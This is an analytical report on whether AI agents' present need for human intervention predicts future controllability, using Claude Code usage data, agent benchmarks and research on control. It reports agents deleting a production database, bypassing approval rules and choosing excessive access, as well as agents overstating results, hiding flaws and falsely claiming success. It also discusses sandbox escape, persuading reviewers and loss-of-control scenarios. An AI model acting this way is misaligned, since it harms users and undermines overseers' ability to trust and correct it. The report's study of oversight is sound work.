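# Does today's need for human intervention say anything about future controllability?

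## The argument from frequent correction, and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is a computer program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal set by a person. It chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running code, filling in web forms or sending messages, whereas a chatbot returns an answer and leaves the person to act. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of the term. OpenAI emphasises that agents work independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own steps and use of tools.

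In practice this independence has limits. People approve agents' commands, point out mistakes, supply passwords, change their minds halfway through and sometimes shut the agent down. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Fortune (2026) that an always-on agent can work for a long time but is "like a toddler that needs to be overseen". Some people find this reassuring. *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) notes that technology leaders answer public fears about AI by promising that there will always be humans in the loop, meaning people who take part in the system's decisions.

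### The argument

Put in order, the reasoning behind the comfort looks like this:

1. AI agents often need people to correct, inform or rescue them.
2. A system that often needs people cannot get far without them.
3. So people have control of AI agents now.
4. Agents will go on needing people as they improve.
5. So people will keep control of AI agents.

Premise 1 is about the present, and anyone with good records can check it. Premise 2 is a general claim about dependence that isn't tied to a particular time. Only premise 4 is about the future. A count of today's interventions supports premise 4 only if there is also some reason to expect the count to stay high.

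The argument also has a gap concerning the present. A system that "cannot get far" without people is under their control only if it cannot do serious harm before someone steps in. A new cashier who asks the manager for help twenty times a day, for example, can still empty the till between requests. The people the system needs must also be able to stop it as well as help it.

One reason to expect the need for human intervention to last is commercial. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on how AI will spread through the economy, predicts that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors for businesses to profit from using it, so the risks act as a "natural check" on giving AI too much control. The essay allows for exceptions, such as a firm so large that it does enormous damage before its carelessness ruins it. The check also depends on the business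 noticing the errors and bearing the harm, so it weakens as errors become rarer or when the harm falls on others.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives another reason in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. He argues that however intelligent agents become, a chief executive will still know things they do not, and may realise only on seeing the blueprint of a new factory that she forgot to mention a design goal. He concludes that it will always make sense for agents to ask people before acting. This need does not fade as agents become more skilled, so it supports the forecast well. It gives weaker support to the conclusion about control, because an agent without the executive's private knowledge can still build the wrong factory.

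Lee's case relies on deliberate precautions as well as on the need for human intervention. The precautions are sandboxes, which are closed computing environments holding only the files a task requires, and human review of proposals before anyone carries them out. One reader replied that a sandbox works only while the agent cannot hack its way out, and that review works only while the agent cannot talk people into approving. If so, the precautions also depend on limits to what the agent can do.

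AI Impacts sets out a contrary argument in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. In it, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, people hand most decisions over to them, and humanity loses control of the future. This contradicts the forecast that human intervention will continue to be needed, but much of the argument shares the assumption that people's control depends on whether their intervention is needed. If need and control can each exist without the other, both arguments have a problem.

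### Intervention and controllability

An intervention is any act by which a person approves, corrects, informs, redirects or stops a system while it works. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for temporary changes only. Turning the knob on an office coffee machine for a single cup is an intervention, but changing the preset for everyone is a reconfiguration, and an emergency stop is neither. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly and includes retraining or redesigning the system. Emergency stops have to count as interventions when judging control. Redesign is better treated separately, because it happens between jobs and changes how often people must step in later.

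That last effect matters for the forecast because frequent correction today can be one of the causes of less correction later. Herrmann advises that when people keep making the same intervention, someone should change the system so that the intervention is no longer needed. The link is more direct in robotics. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a person takes over from a robot that is making a mistake, the takeover supplies training data that corrects the error.

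The intervention rate is the number of interventions per unit of work, such as a session, a task, an hour or a mile. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) define it for agents that browse websites as the number of unbroken periods of human control divided by the total number of actions the human and agent took. Because a single click and a long takeover each count as one period, they also measure intensity, the ratio of human steps to agent steps.

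The total number of interventions is the rate multiplied by the amount of work, so it can rise while the rate falls. If the rate halves while the work quadruples, the total doubles, even though each agent does twice as much work between interventions. A large, busy human staff is therefore no evidence that agents need people as much as they used to.

Controllability is people's ability to notice what a system does, to stop or change it in time, and to make the correction last. Any one of these can fail while the others work. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who oversees an AI system must understand enough to recognise when to act, and must have the power to do so. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it assigns the responsibility without the power.

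The words "in time" separate control from much of what is called oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) adopts a definition of control from management research, the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and limits it to measures that work before or during operation. Oversight, as the paper uses the term, often comes afterwards. A manager who reads the log in the morning has oversight of last night's run but no control over it. The paper also draws on control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, to add that steering a system requires knowing how it behaves and getting enough feedback from it.

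Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more broadly, as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that runs until the goal is met. They insist on specifying who is in control and at what level, since one group may have control of a situation in which another has lost it. Control also depends on how a model is deployed, so the same model can be controllable in one company but not in another. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied documented failures of deployed agents and concluded that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends not only on the underlying model but also on how much work the agent does between points of human involvement.

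### Needing intervention and being open to it

Under these definitions, how often a system needs people and how well people can control it are separate questions, and everyday examples exist for every combination of answers.

| | Easy to stop or correct | Hard to stop or correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Often needs intervention** | A learner driver beside an instructor with a second brake pedal | A puppy off the lead that runs off every few minutes and ignores its name |
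| **Rarely needs intervention** | A lift with a stop button and safety brakes | A firework rocket after someone has lit the fuse |

The argument that frequent correction is reassuring fits a learner driver. It does not fit a puppy whose owner intervenes constantly because the interventions don't work. A lift is a problem for the pessimists' view, because it rarely needs correcting and is still easy to stop, since engineers deliberately gave it brakes and a stop button. The worrying case would be an agent that resembled a firework. It would go right so often that nobody practised correcting it, so nobody would be able to correct it when it went wrong.

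Developers can also move an agent from one row of the table to the other without changing its abilities. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy, the extent to which an agent works without its user, as a design decision separate from capability. It describes five roles for the user, in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A developer can have a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. A high intervention rate may therefore reflect a cautious setting rather than the limits of what the agent could do unaided.

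A cautious setting does not guarantee control either. When Lee tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it asked for permission before running potentially harmful commands. He often did not understand what a command was for. The requests soon annoyed him, and he began giving blanket permission for common commands. Each approval was an intervention, but the early approvals gave him little control, and blanket permission later made many of them unnecessary.

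### Four causes of intervention

People step in for different reasons, and a bare count mixes them up.

The most familiar cause of intervention is lack of skill. Huq and colleagues describe web agents that click the wrong element or repeat a useless action until the user intervenes. In one real coding session from *SWE-chat* (2026), the agent reported a successful repair, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken. An agent can also do some parts of a job well and others badly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recalls an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks but also sold metal cubes below cost.

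An agent may also need human intervention because it lacks information or access. It may reach a paywall, or a login page for which only the user has the password, and greater skill at the task would not supply what is missing.

Sometimes people correct an agent because their request was incomplete. Participants in the study by Huq and colleagues often didn't realise they cared about the brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one. People also change their minds about bigger things, and may then redirect an agent that has done exactly what they first asked.

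The remaining cause is an action the person did not authorise. Wang and colleagues describe a Replit coding agent that deleted a company founder's live production database during a freeze on all changes. In another of their cases, Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, inherited an engineer's access rights while fixing a bug, bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service offline.

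Only unauthorised actions bear directly on control, because only they cross a limit that people have set and so test whether it holds. Someone who helps an agent past a login page or names a brand of toothpaste is helping it finish the job, and the ease of doing so doesn't show whether a prohibition would hold. Even for unauthorised actions, a count of interventions is hard to interpret, because each one shows both that a limit failed and that someone noticed in time. The founder in the Replit case learned of the deletion only after it was complete, so a count of timely interventions would have left out the failure that mattered most.

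The causes can also be hard to tell apart. In another *SWE-chat* session, a user asked the agent to update a README file, which contains a program's instructions, and the agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The agent could have misread the request or gone beyond what the user had allowed. Growing skill can even turn one cause into another, because a less skilled agent without a password stops and asks, while a more skilled one may find a way in that nobody offered it.

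Lack of skill can limit the harm an agent does without giving anybody control over the agent. If a harmful project takes 100 steps, and an agent gets each step right with probability 0.95 and cannot recover from an error, its chance of finishing alone is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6 per cent. Safety specialists use this idea in what they call an inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. But if the probability for each step rises to 0.99, the chance of finishing becomes about 37 per cent, and real agents improve their odds further by repairing some of their own mistakes. Lack of skill also protects only against harms that take many difficult steps, which excludes harms such as deleting a database, since that can take a single easy step.

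### Three answers to test

The frequent need for human intervention may reflect a real safety margin, which is the gap between what a system can do now and what it would need to do to cause serious harm that people couldn't stop. This is true only if the failures that require intervention come from missing abilities, serious harm requires those same abilities, and the failures persist in newer systems.

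The need for human intervention may instead be shrinking, so that it protects people today but will protect them less next year. In that case, it matters how fast the need is shrinking. One way to track this is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent completes with a stated probability. If the need shrinks faster than people build other means of control, the reassurance it offers is temporary.

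How often people intervene may instead depend on factors such as how restrictive the settings are, how vague the requests are, or how closely the user is watching. If so, a high intervention rate is no reassurance about future controllability, and a decline isn't by itself cause for alarm.

Each of these answers can be right about different interventions in the same record. In one afternoon with a coding agent, a developer may click through a permission request, explain an unwritten requirement, and rewrite a function that next year's model will get right. All three are logged as interventions, but only the last was needed because of something the agent was unable to do.

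## Claude Code: why people step in, and how often

Claude Code sessions leave records of developers' approvals, answers and interruptions, so Anthropic can count how often people step in and look for the reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but on the API it can see only separate tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message.

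Each turn in a Claude Code session begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

The data come from one company's models, and the Claude Code part is overwhelmingly programming, where people can check an agent's work by running it. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions, so Claude read them and judged how complex each task was, whether it succeeded and why people had interrupted. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that a tool call had no human involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the figures for human involvement on the API are upper limits.

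### How fast the need fell

The data most relevant to the future come from Anthropic's own staff, whose average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in four months. If they kept falling by the same proportion every month, they would halve about every 5.6 months (4 × ln 2 ÷ ln(5.4/3.3)). On this path, staff would have intervened about 1.6 times per session in June 2026 and about 0.8 times in December 2026.

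Two data points cannot show that the decline has this shape. A straight line through them drops by about half an intervention a month and reaches zero in June 2026. A curve that levels off at three interventions, as it would if people always had something to add, fits just as well. Small errors in the averages would also change the halving time. It would be 7 months if the true averages were 5.2 and 3.5, but 4.7 months if they were 5.6 and 3.1.

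In an earlier study of its own workforce, Anthropic (2025) found that the number of actions Claude Code took before needing human input rose from about 10 to about 20 in the six months to August 2025. Human input per action therefore halved in six months, which is close to the 5.6-month figure and offers a partial check on it. But the two measures count different things, and both describe engineers who get new tools early and work for the company that makes them.

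The reason for the fall in average interventions per session is also somewhat uncertain, because a session is not a fixed amount of work. Shorter sessions would lower the average even if the agent had not improved. Harder tasks would raise it, in which case the agent improved more than the average suggests. The doubled success rate covers only the hardest of four classes of task, so it does not show that people intervened less on those tasks.

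Anthropic thinks people hold the agent back more than they need to, and calls the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy they exercise a "deployment overhang". One piece of evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without the jumps one would expect at each new model release if ability were the only limit. Another is that METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas only one turn in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and the other is the time Claude ran. The smooth growth is the better evidence, though steady improvements to the product could have produced some of it.

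Users may have good reasons for being cautious. More than half of the 132 engineers and researchers in Anthropic's 2025 survey said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, and that they checked Claude's output especially closely when the stakes were high. A test with no real-world consequences does not capture that concern. Even so, users could eliminate the interventions that come from caution by changing their settings, without a better model.

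### What people interrupted for

Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons behind 500,000 interruptions. The table compares the five published reasons with the causes of intervention identified earlier: lack of skill, lack of information or access, an incomplete or changed request, and an unauthorised action.

| Reason for interrupting | Share | Likely cause | Would a more skilled agent reduce it? |
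|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Lack of information or lack of skill | In part |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Lack of skill, or a slow product | Probably |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | None of the four | No |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% | None of the four | No |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | A changed request | No |

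These reasons account for 68 per cent of interruptions. At least 19 per cent of all interruptions (the last three rows combined) would have happened even with a flawless agent.

The largest group of interruptions combines corrections with missing context. Correcting a badly written function will become unnecessary when a model writes the function properly, but someone will still have to supply unwritten facts about how a company's software fits together. If half of the group is missing context of this kind, at least 35 per cent of all interruptions would remain however skilled models became. Experienced users interrupt about 9 per cent of turns, so they would still interrupt about 3 per cent.

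That supports the forecast that agents will keep needing people. But the interruptions most likely to persist are those where someone adds a fact, takes over a step or has a new idea, and they are weak evidence about control.

Unauthorised action does not appear among the published reasons. Some cases may be in the "excessive" group, since an agent that does too much may also do something forbidden, and others may be among the reasons left off the list. Unauthorised actions may also be rare. But people interrupt only what they notice, so the list would look the same if most unauthorised actions went unnoticed.

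### When the agent asks

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. In 35 per cent of the stops Anthropic examined, Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 21 per cent it gathered test results or other diagnostic information. It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent, to ask for missing credentials or access in 12 per cent, and to get approval before acting in 11 per cent.

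The agent asks these questions when the work gets difficult, but it could often have carried on without an answer. That makes them a poor measure of a safety margin, which is a gap in what the system can do. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the habit is more like a built-in safeguard than a lack of skill. It need not disappear as the agent improves, but it protects people only as long as it works.

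Asking the user works only if the agent recognises that there is something to ask about. Anthropic's August article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two cases in which Claude did not stop to ask. Both involved a setting in which an automated check, instead of the user, approves or blocks each action. In one case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The automated check blocked both actions.

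Agents can also fail to show which of their requests are urgent. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, relates an Anthropic engineer's complaint that agents are like small children, who call for help just as urgently to get a juice box opened as they do for a bleeding finger. People then have to work out for themselves which requests matter, so an agent that asks more often may leave them less time for the one that should have stopped the work.

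### Watching more, or reviewing less

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions one by one. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

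Alternatively, experienced users may mostly review less. The Decoder, an AI news site, summarised the same data by saying that these users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

A rough calculation shows that the interruption rate is weak evidence of how closely users watch Claude. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user prompt leads to about 10 actions on average. If every action needs approval unless the user has switched approvals off, then over 100 turns of 10 actions each, a new user would face about 800 approval decisions and interrupt 5 times, while an experienced user would face 600 and interrupt 9 times. The experienced user gives up 200 chances to refuse an action and interrupts four more times. Those four interruptions could come from someone who watches everything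 closely, or from someone who glances at the screen now and then and sees that Claude is stuck.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The data also include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the tool more from the start, and people who distrusted it may have stopped using it.

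Anthropic's article on auto mode, published six months later, has better evidence about how well people review. Users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests they see. Most of those commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic also had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced the text of one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. People who supervise other automated systems show a similar loss of attention.

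The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It missed 116, and the testers refused just 6 of those. The testers would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the check's. So having a person back up the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and may have cared less than a developer whose files were at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a new default setting for its product. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in real sessions, though only among those its safety systems had already flagged. Claude did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions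 with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

These results weaken both accounts of the experienced user. If people were barely reading the permission requests, someone who switches them off gives up less protection than the 200 lost approvals suggest. But Anthropic's account also assumes that the user is watching, and an interruption rate does not show that. The best sign that people pay attention to some things is that they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. A plan is a single decision about the user's own goals, whereas permission requests arrive by the dozen and often concern commands the user does not understand.

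The study of 400,000 sessions found a similar division. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions (how to do it). That may be a sensible way to share the work, but it leaves a gap in control, because an agent can carry out an approved plan with a destructive command that nobody reading the plan would see.

Human involvement also becomes less common as tasks become more complex. On the API, 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic explains that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. A customer might also review the finished compiler without Anthropic seeing it.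 Later review is enough for most actions, since only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, though that is still 8,000 in every million.

Anthropic has not published a later version of the interruption figures, and changes to its products would now make a comparison difficult. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and in late October the company began extending it to most of its other apps. A user who once approved dozens of commands in an afternoon may now be asked to approve none. That user's intervention rate will have fallen sharply, even if the agent is no more capable than before. Control may also have improved, if the automated check works as well in ordinary use as it did in the experiment, but any added protection would come from the check rather than from the agent's need for people.

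### Attention per line of code

Reviewing also becomes harder when there is more to review. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and the company's average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic submitted it on 26 October, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes an amended version from the following week.

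If engineers spend as much time on their code as they did in 2024, each line now gets at most one forty-fifth as much attention. For example, an engineer who spent two hours a day writing and checking 100 lines would have spent 72 seconds on each. At 4,500 lines a day, the same two hours allow 1.6 seconds per line. A full eight-hour day would allow 6.4 seconds per line, and spending 72 seconds on each would take 90 hours a day.

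There is some reason to doubt the 45-fold figure. The Decoder, citing an earlier Anthropic publication, reported that engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output may have grown more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, or the company may have changed what it counts. The two figures in the amended filing also look odd together. If both referred to lines of code, the share that Claude did not write could be as much as 4.5 times an engineer's entire output in 2024, which is hard to believe if people typed all of it. The total may include files that other software generated. But even if output grew only eightfold, each line would get an eighth of the attention it used to get.

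*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate estimate, based on the time a person would need to read the text that employees' agents produce rather than on lines of code. Hochstein reports that, for engineering and research staff, reading one week's output at 250 words a minute would take 424 hours. In a 40-hour week spent only reading, a person could get through about 9 per cent of it.

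Nobody needs to read all of an agent's output. Much of it records routine steps, a good engineer knows where to look, and automated tests and other agents can also check code. But someone who reads only part of the output has to choose the right part, often with the help of a summary from the agent that did the work.

Companies also have a strong incentive to need people less. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the same research that agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. Without any waiting, the same sessions would take a fifth of the time. A company whose agents wait this much can make them far more productive, without improving their skills, by letting them ask less or by answering them automatically. Errors that cost it money will discourage it from going too far, as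 the argument for a natural commercial check predicts. But the delay caused by each question is visible, while the harm the question might have prevented usually stays hypothetical.

So far, paying less attention to the code has not obviously made it worse. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than code written by people. This is evidence against the assumption that code must be bad if nobody has read it closely. It is weaker evidence about control, because engineers reverse a change only after somebody finds a reason to, so faults that nobody has noticed count as successes.

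## Agent benchmarks: what kinds of failure call for a human

Anthropic's usage records show only the failures that somebody noticed. In a benchmark, researchers give agents a fixed set of tasks and score every result, so they also catch failures that a user might have missed. Benchmarks can therefore help show whether agents that seem to need less help are failing less often or just less visibly.

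Agent benchmarks leave out much of what makes people step in. The request rarely changes halfway through a task, and the agent usually has all the access it needs, so most of the failures reflect a lack of skill.

### How a failure analysis works

A benchmark score gives the share of tasks an agent completed, but not what went wrong with the rest. To find that out, someone has to read the records of the runs.

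In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 100 published scientific papers into research tasks. Each task described what scientists knew and what puzzled them, but withheld the paper's answer. Eight combinations of model and software attempted every task, producing 800 runs that averaged 92 steps.

Experts read complete runs, including code and data files, and noted what went wrong. They grouped similar faults and kept reading until they found no new kinds, which gave 45 patterns. Three experts then independently labelled the same 50 runs and refined the definitions over five rounds. Labelling all 800 runs by hand would have cost too much, so an AI judge labelled them, citing a file or log line for each fault.

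The judge and the experts agreed on 92 per cent of labels, but two people labelling at random at the same rates would agree about two-thirds of the time, because most patterns are absent from most runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Kappa was 0.85 among the experts and 0.75 between the judge and the experts.

The judge found about 16 failure patterns per run. Crashes, broken commands and other engineering faults made up only 7.9 per cent of these. In 78 per cent of runs the agent overstated its results and hid negative ones, and in 72 per cent its report described a method that its code did not carry out. In the most common pattern, which appeared in 82.5 per cent of runs, the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and then presented the conclusion unchanged.

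That last figure is less certain than the others, because Fei and colleagues have lower confidence in labels that depend on judging an agent's reasoning. The counts also ignore severity, so a minor overstatement is weighted the same as a faked result. But if the figure is roughly right, many of these failures would be easy for a person to catch. The agent has already written down what is wrong, so somebody only has to read it and send the work back.

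### Failures that look like success

*Done Is Not Correct*, a 2026 study of agents that design three-dimensional parts, distinguishes loud failures from silent ones. A failure is loud if the agent produces no valid shape, which is obvious to anyone. It is silent if the shape is valid and the agent reports that it has finished, but the part fails at least one check, for example because a hole is in the wrong place. Finding a silent failure requires measuring the part.

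*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu et al., 2026) tested seven models on 306 engineering tasks in professional software and recorded how each failed run ended. The table counts a failure as visible if the agent ran out of turns or time, admitted failure or lost its desktop.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Visible failures | Failures reported as complete | Visible share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.7 | 43 | 124 | 26% |
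| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 24 | 162 | 13% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 26.3 | 137 | 87 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.1 | 134 | 90 | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.9 | 166 | 55 | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 24.3 | 104 | 126 | 45% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 186 | 68 | 73% |

Suppose a supervisor steps in only when a run visibly fails. The supervisor would intervene 186 times with Qwen3.8 Flash, the weakest model, and 24 times with GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 87 per cent. But failed runs fall by only 27 per cent, from 254 to 186. Most of the apparent improvement comes from a lower detection rate, the share of events needing intervention that someone notices in time to act. The detection rate drops from 73 to 13 per cent.

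A real engineer would inspect at least some finished designs and catch more than this. The turn limit also makes the weaker models look better, since some of their runs might have ended in a false report of completion if they had continued. Some of the checks are stricter than a customer would be. One run failed because a log file was 478 bytes long and the task required 500. Still, the two strongest models reported more failures as complete than any other model except Kimi K3, which matters to anyone who assumes that an agent has succeeded because it raises no problems.

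Other benchmarks show a similar change. In *WorldBench* (2026), which tests agents in many languages, stronger models mostly failed by producing wrong output, while the smallest models most often ran out of steps. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), stronger models tended to leave out actions the task required, while weaker ones used the wrong tools or repeated themselves. An omitted action is harder to spot than a wrong or repeated one because it leaves no entry in the record.

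However, skill does not make false reports inevitable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures how often agents report that a task is complete when the state of the system shows it is not. This rate of false success ranged from 13 to 89 per cent across models on the same benchmarks. It was higher on easier tasks because agents declared success after only a brief look around.

Good behaviour in a tidy test also does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found that 16 models overclaimed in 27 per cent of runs under ordinary conditions, and in 61 per cent when several hazards, such as planted instructions and software faults, were combined. The six models that overclaimed least under ordinary conditions had the largest increases. Agents abandoned the task in at most 0.5 per cent of runs, so a human who stepped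 in only when an agent gave up would have missed almost all of these failures.

Visible failures often don't need a person to fix them. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), programming agents overlooked the error in their own reasoning in 76 per cent of cases but still solved 72 per cent of tasks, because failing tests and error messages alerted them. Agents operating ordinary computer programs usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 per cent of tasks, because they had little feedback to show whether a repair had worked. Good automatic checks therefore let agents fix many visible errors, leaving people with the ones the checks miss.

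Some of those errors occur in tasks the benchmark scores as successes. A safety audit in the same work flagged 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting files late in a long run to free up space. None was necessary for the task, 75 per cent were irreversible, and in 97 per cent the agent acknowledged no risk. These are much closer to unauthorised actions than to failures of skill, and a higher success rate would not reveal them.

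### Passing tests and passing review

Automatic tests can also pass work that an expert would reject. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, accepts a fix if the program then passes a set of tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

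Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR had them review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They approved 68 per cent, and METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34 per cent approval scored 50. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, and their scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores.

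The reasons for rejection ranged from untidy code to changes that did not fix the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code often failed the tests, while Claude Opus 4's more often passed them but was of poor quality. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mostly in code quality. As in EngiWorld, failures that tests could detect gave way to failures that took an expert to detect, but here the new failures were also less serious.

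METR does not interpret the rejections as a limit on what the models could do, because each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually receive comments and revise the work. Many of the rejections therefore call for an ordinary intervention, in which a maintainer explains the project's conventions and asks for another version. An earlier METR comparison is not a useful baseline because it covered only 18 tasks and one model, used METR's own reviewers, and involved much larger changes.

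The results are also old, since the newest model in the review dates from September 2025 and Anthropic alone has released several generations since then. The finding that half would fail review does not necessarily apply to current agents. It is unclear whether the gap between maintainers' scores and automatic scores is closing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at release.

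Old scores can also be wrong because the tests were faulty. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, since their writers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. METR found little sign of this in its own sample. Only one of 27 problems had a repair that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

Tests can also miss security flaws. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs by seven agent systems on security-focused tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code passed its tests but was insecure. Someone who looked only at the test results would have had no reason to step in.

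### Two agents that both score 80 per cent

An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed. Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks every day and average 80 successes. The first fails the same 20 tasks every time, while the second has a 20 per cent chance of failing each task.

If a supervisor caught and corrected every failure, both agents would have the same intervention rate, 20 per 100 tasks. But they require different amounts of oversight capacity, the number of decisions the available people can review well in a given time. A supervisor who can review 40 results a day will catch about eight failures by either agent on the first day. By reviewing different tasks each day, the supervisor will find all 20 tasks the first agent fails within three days, and a person can then take them over. A year later, the supervisor will still be missing about 12 of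 the second agent's failures each day.

Repeating the work has the opposite effect. If the second agent does each task twice, it will succeed both times on about 64 tasks, succeed once on 32 and fail both times on 4. The supervisor can review the 32 disagreements and miss at most about four failures. The first agent, however, will make the same mistakes again. Repetition is also risky when the task is to issue a refund or delete a file, unless the agent works on a copy.

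*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that distinguishes the two agents. For each task, it takes the success rate *p* over repeated runs and calculates (2*p* − 1)², then averages the results across tasks. The first agent scores 1, because *p* is always 1 or 0. The second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

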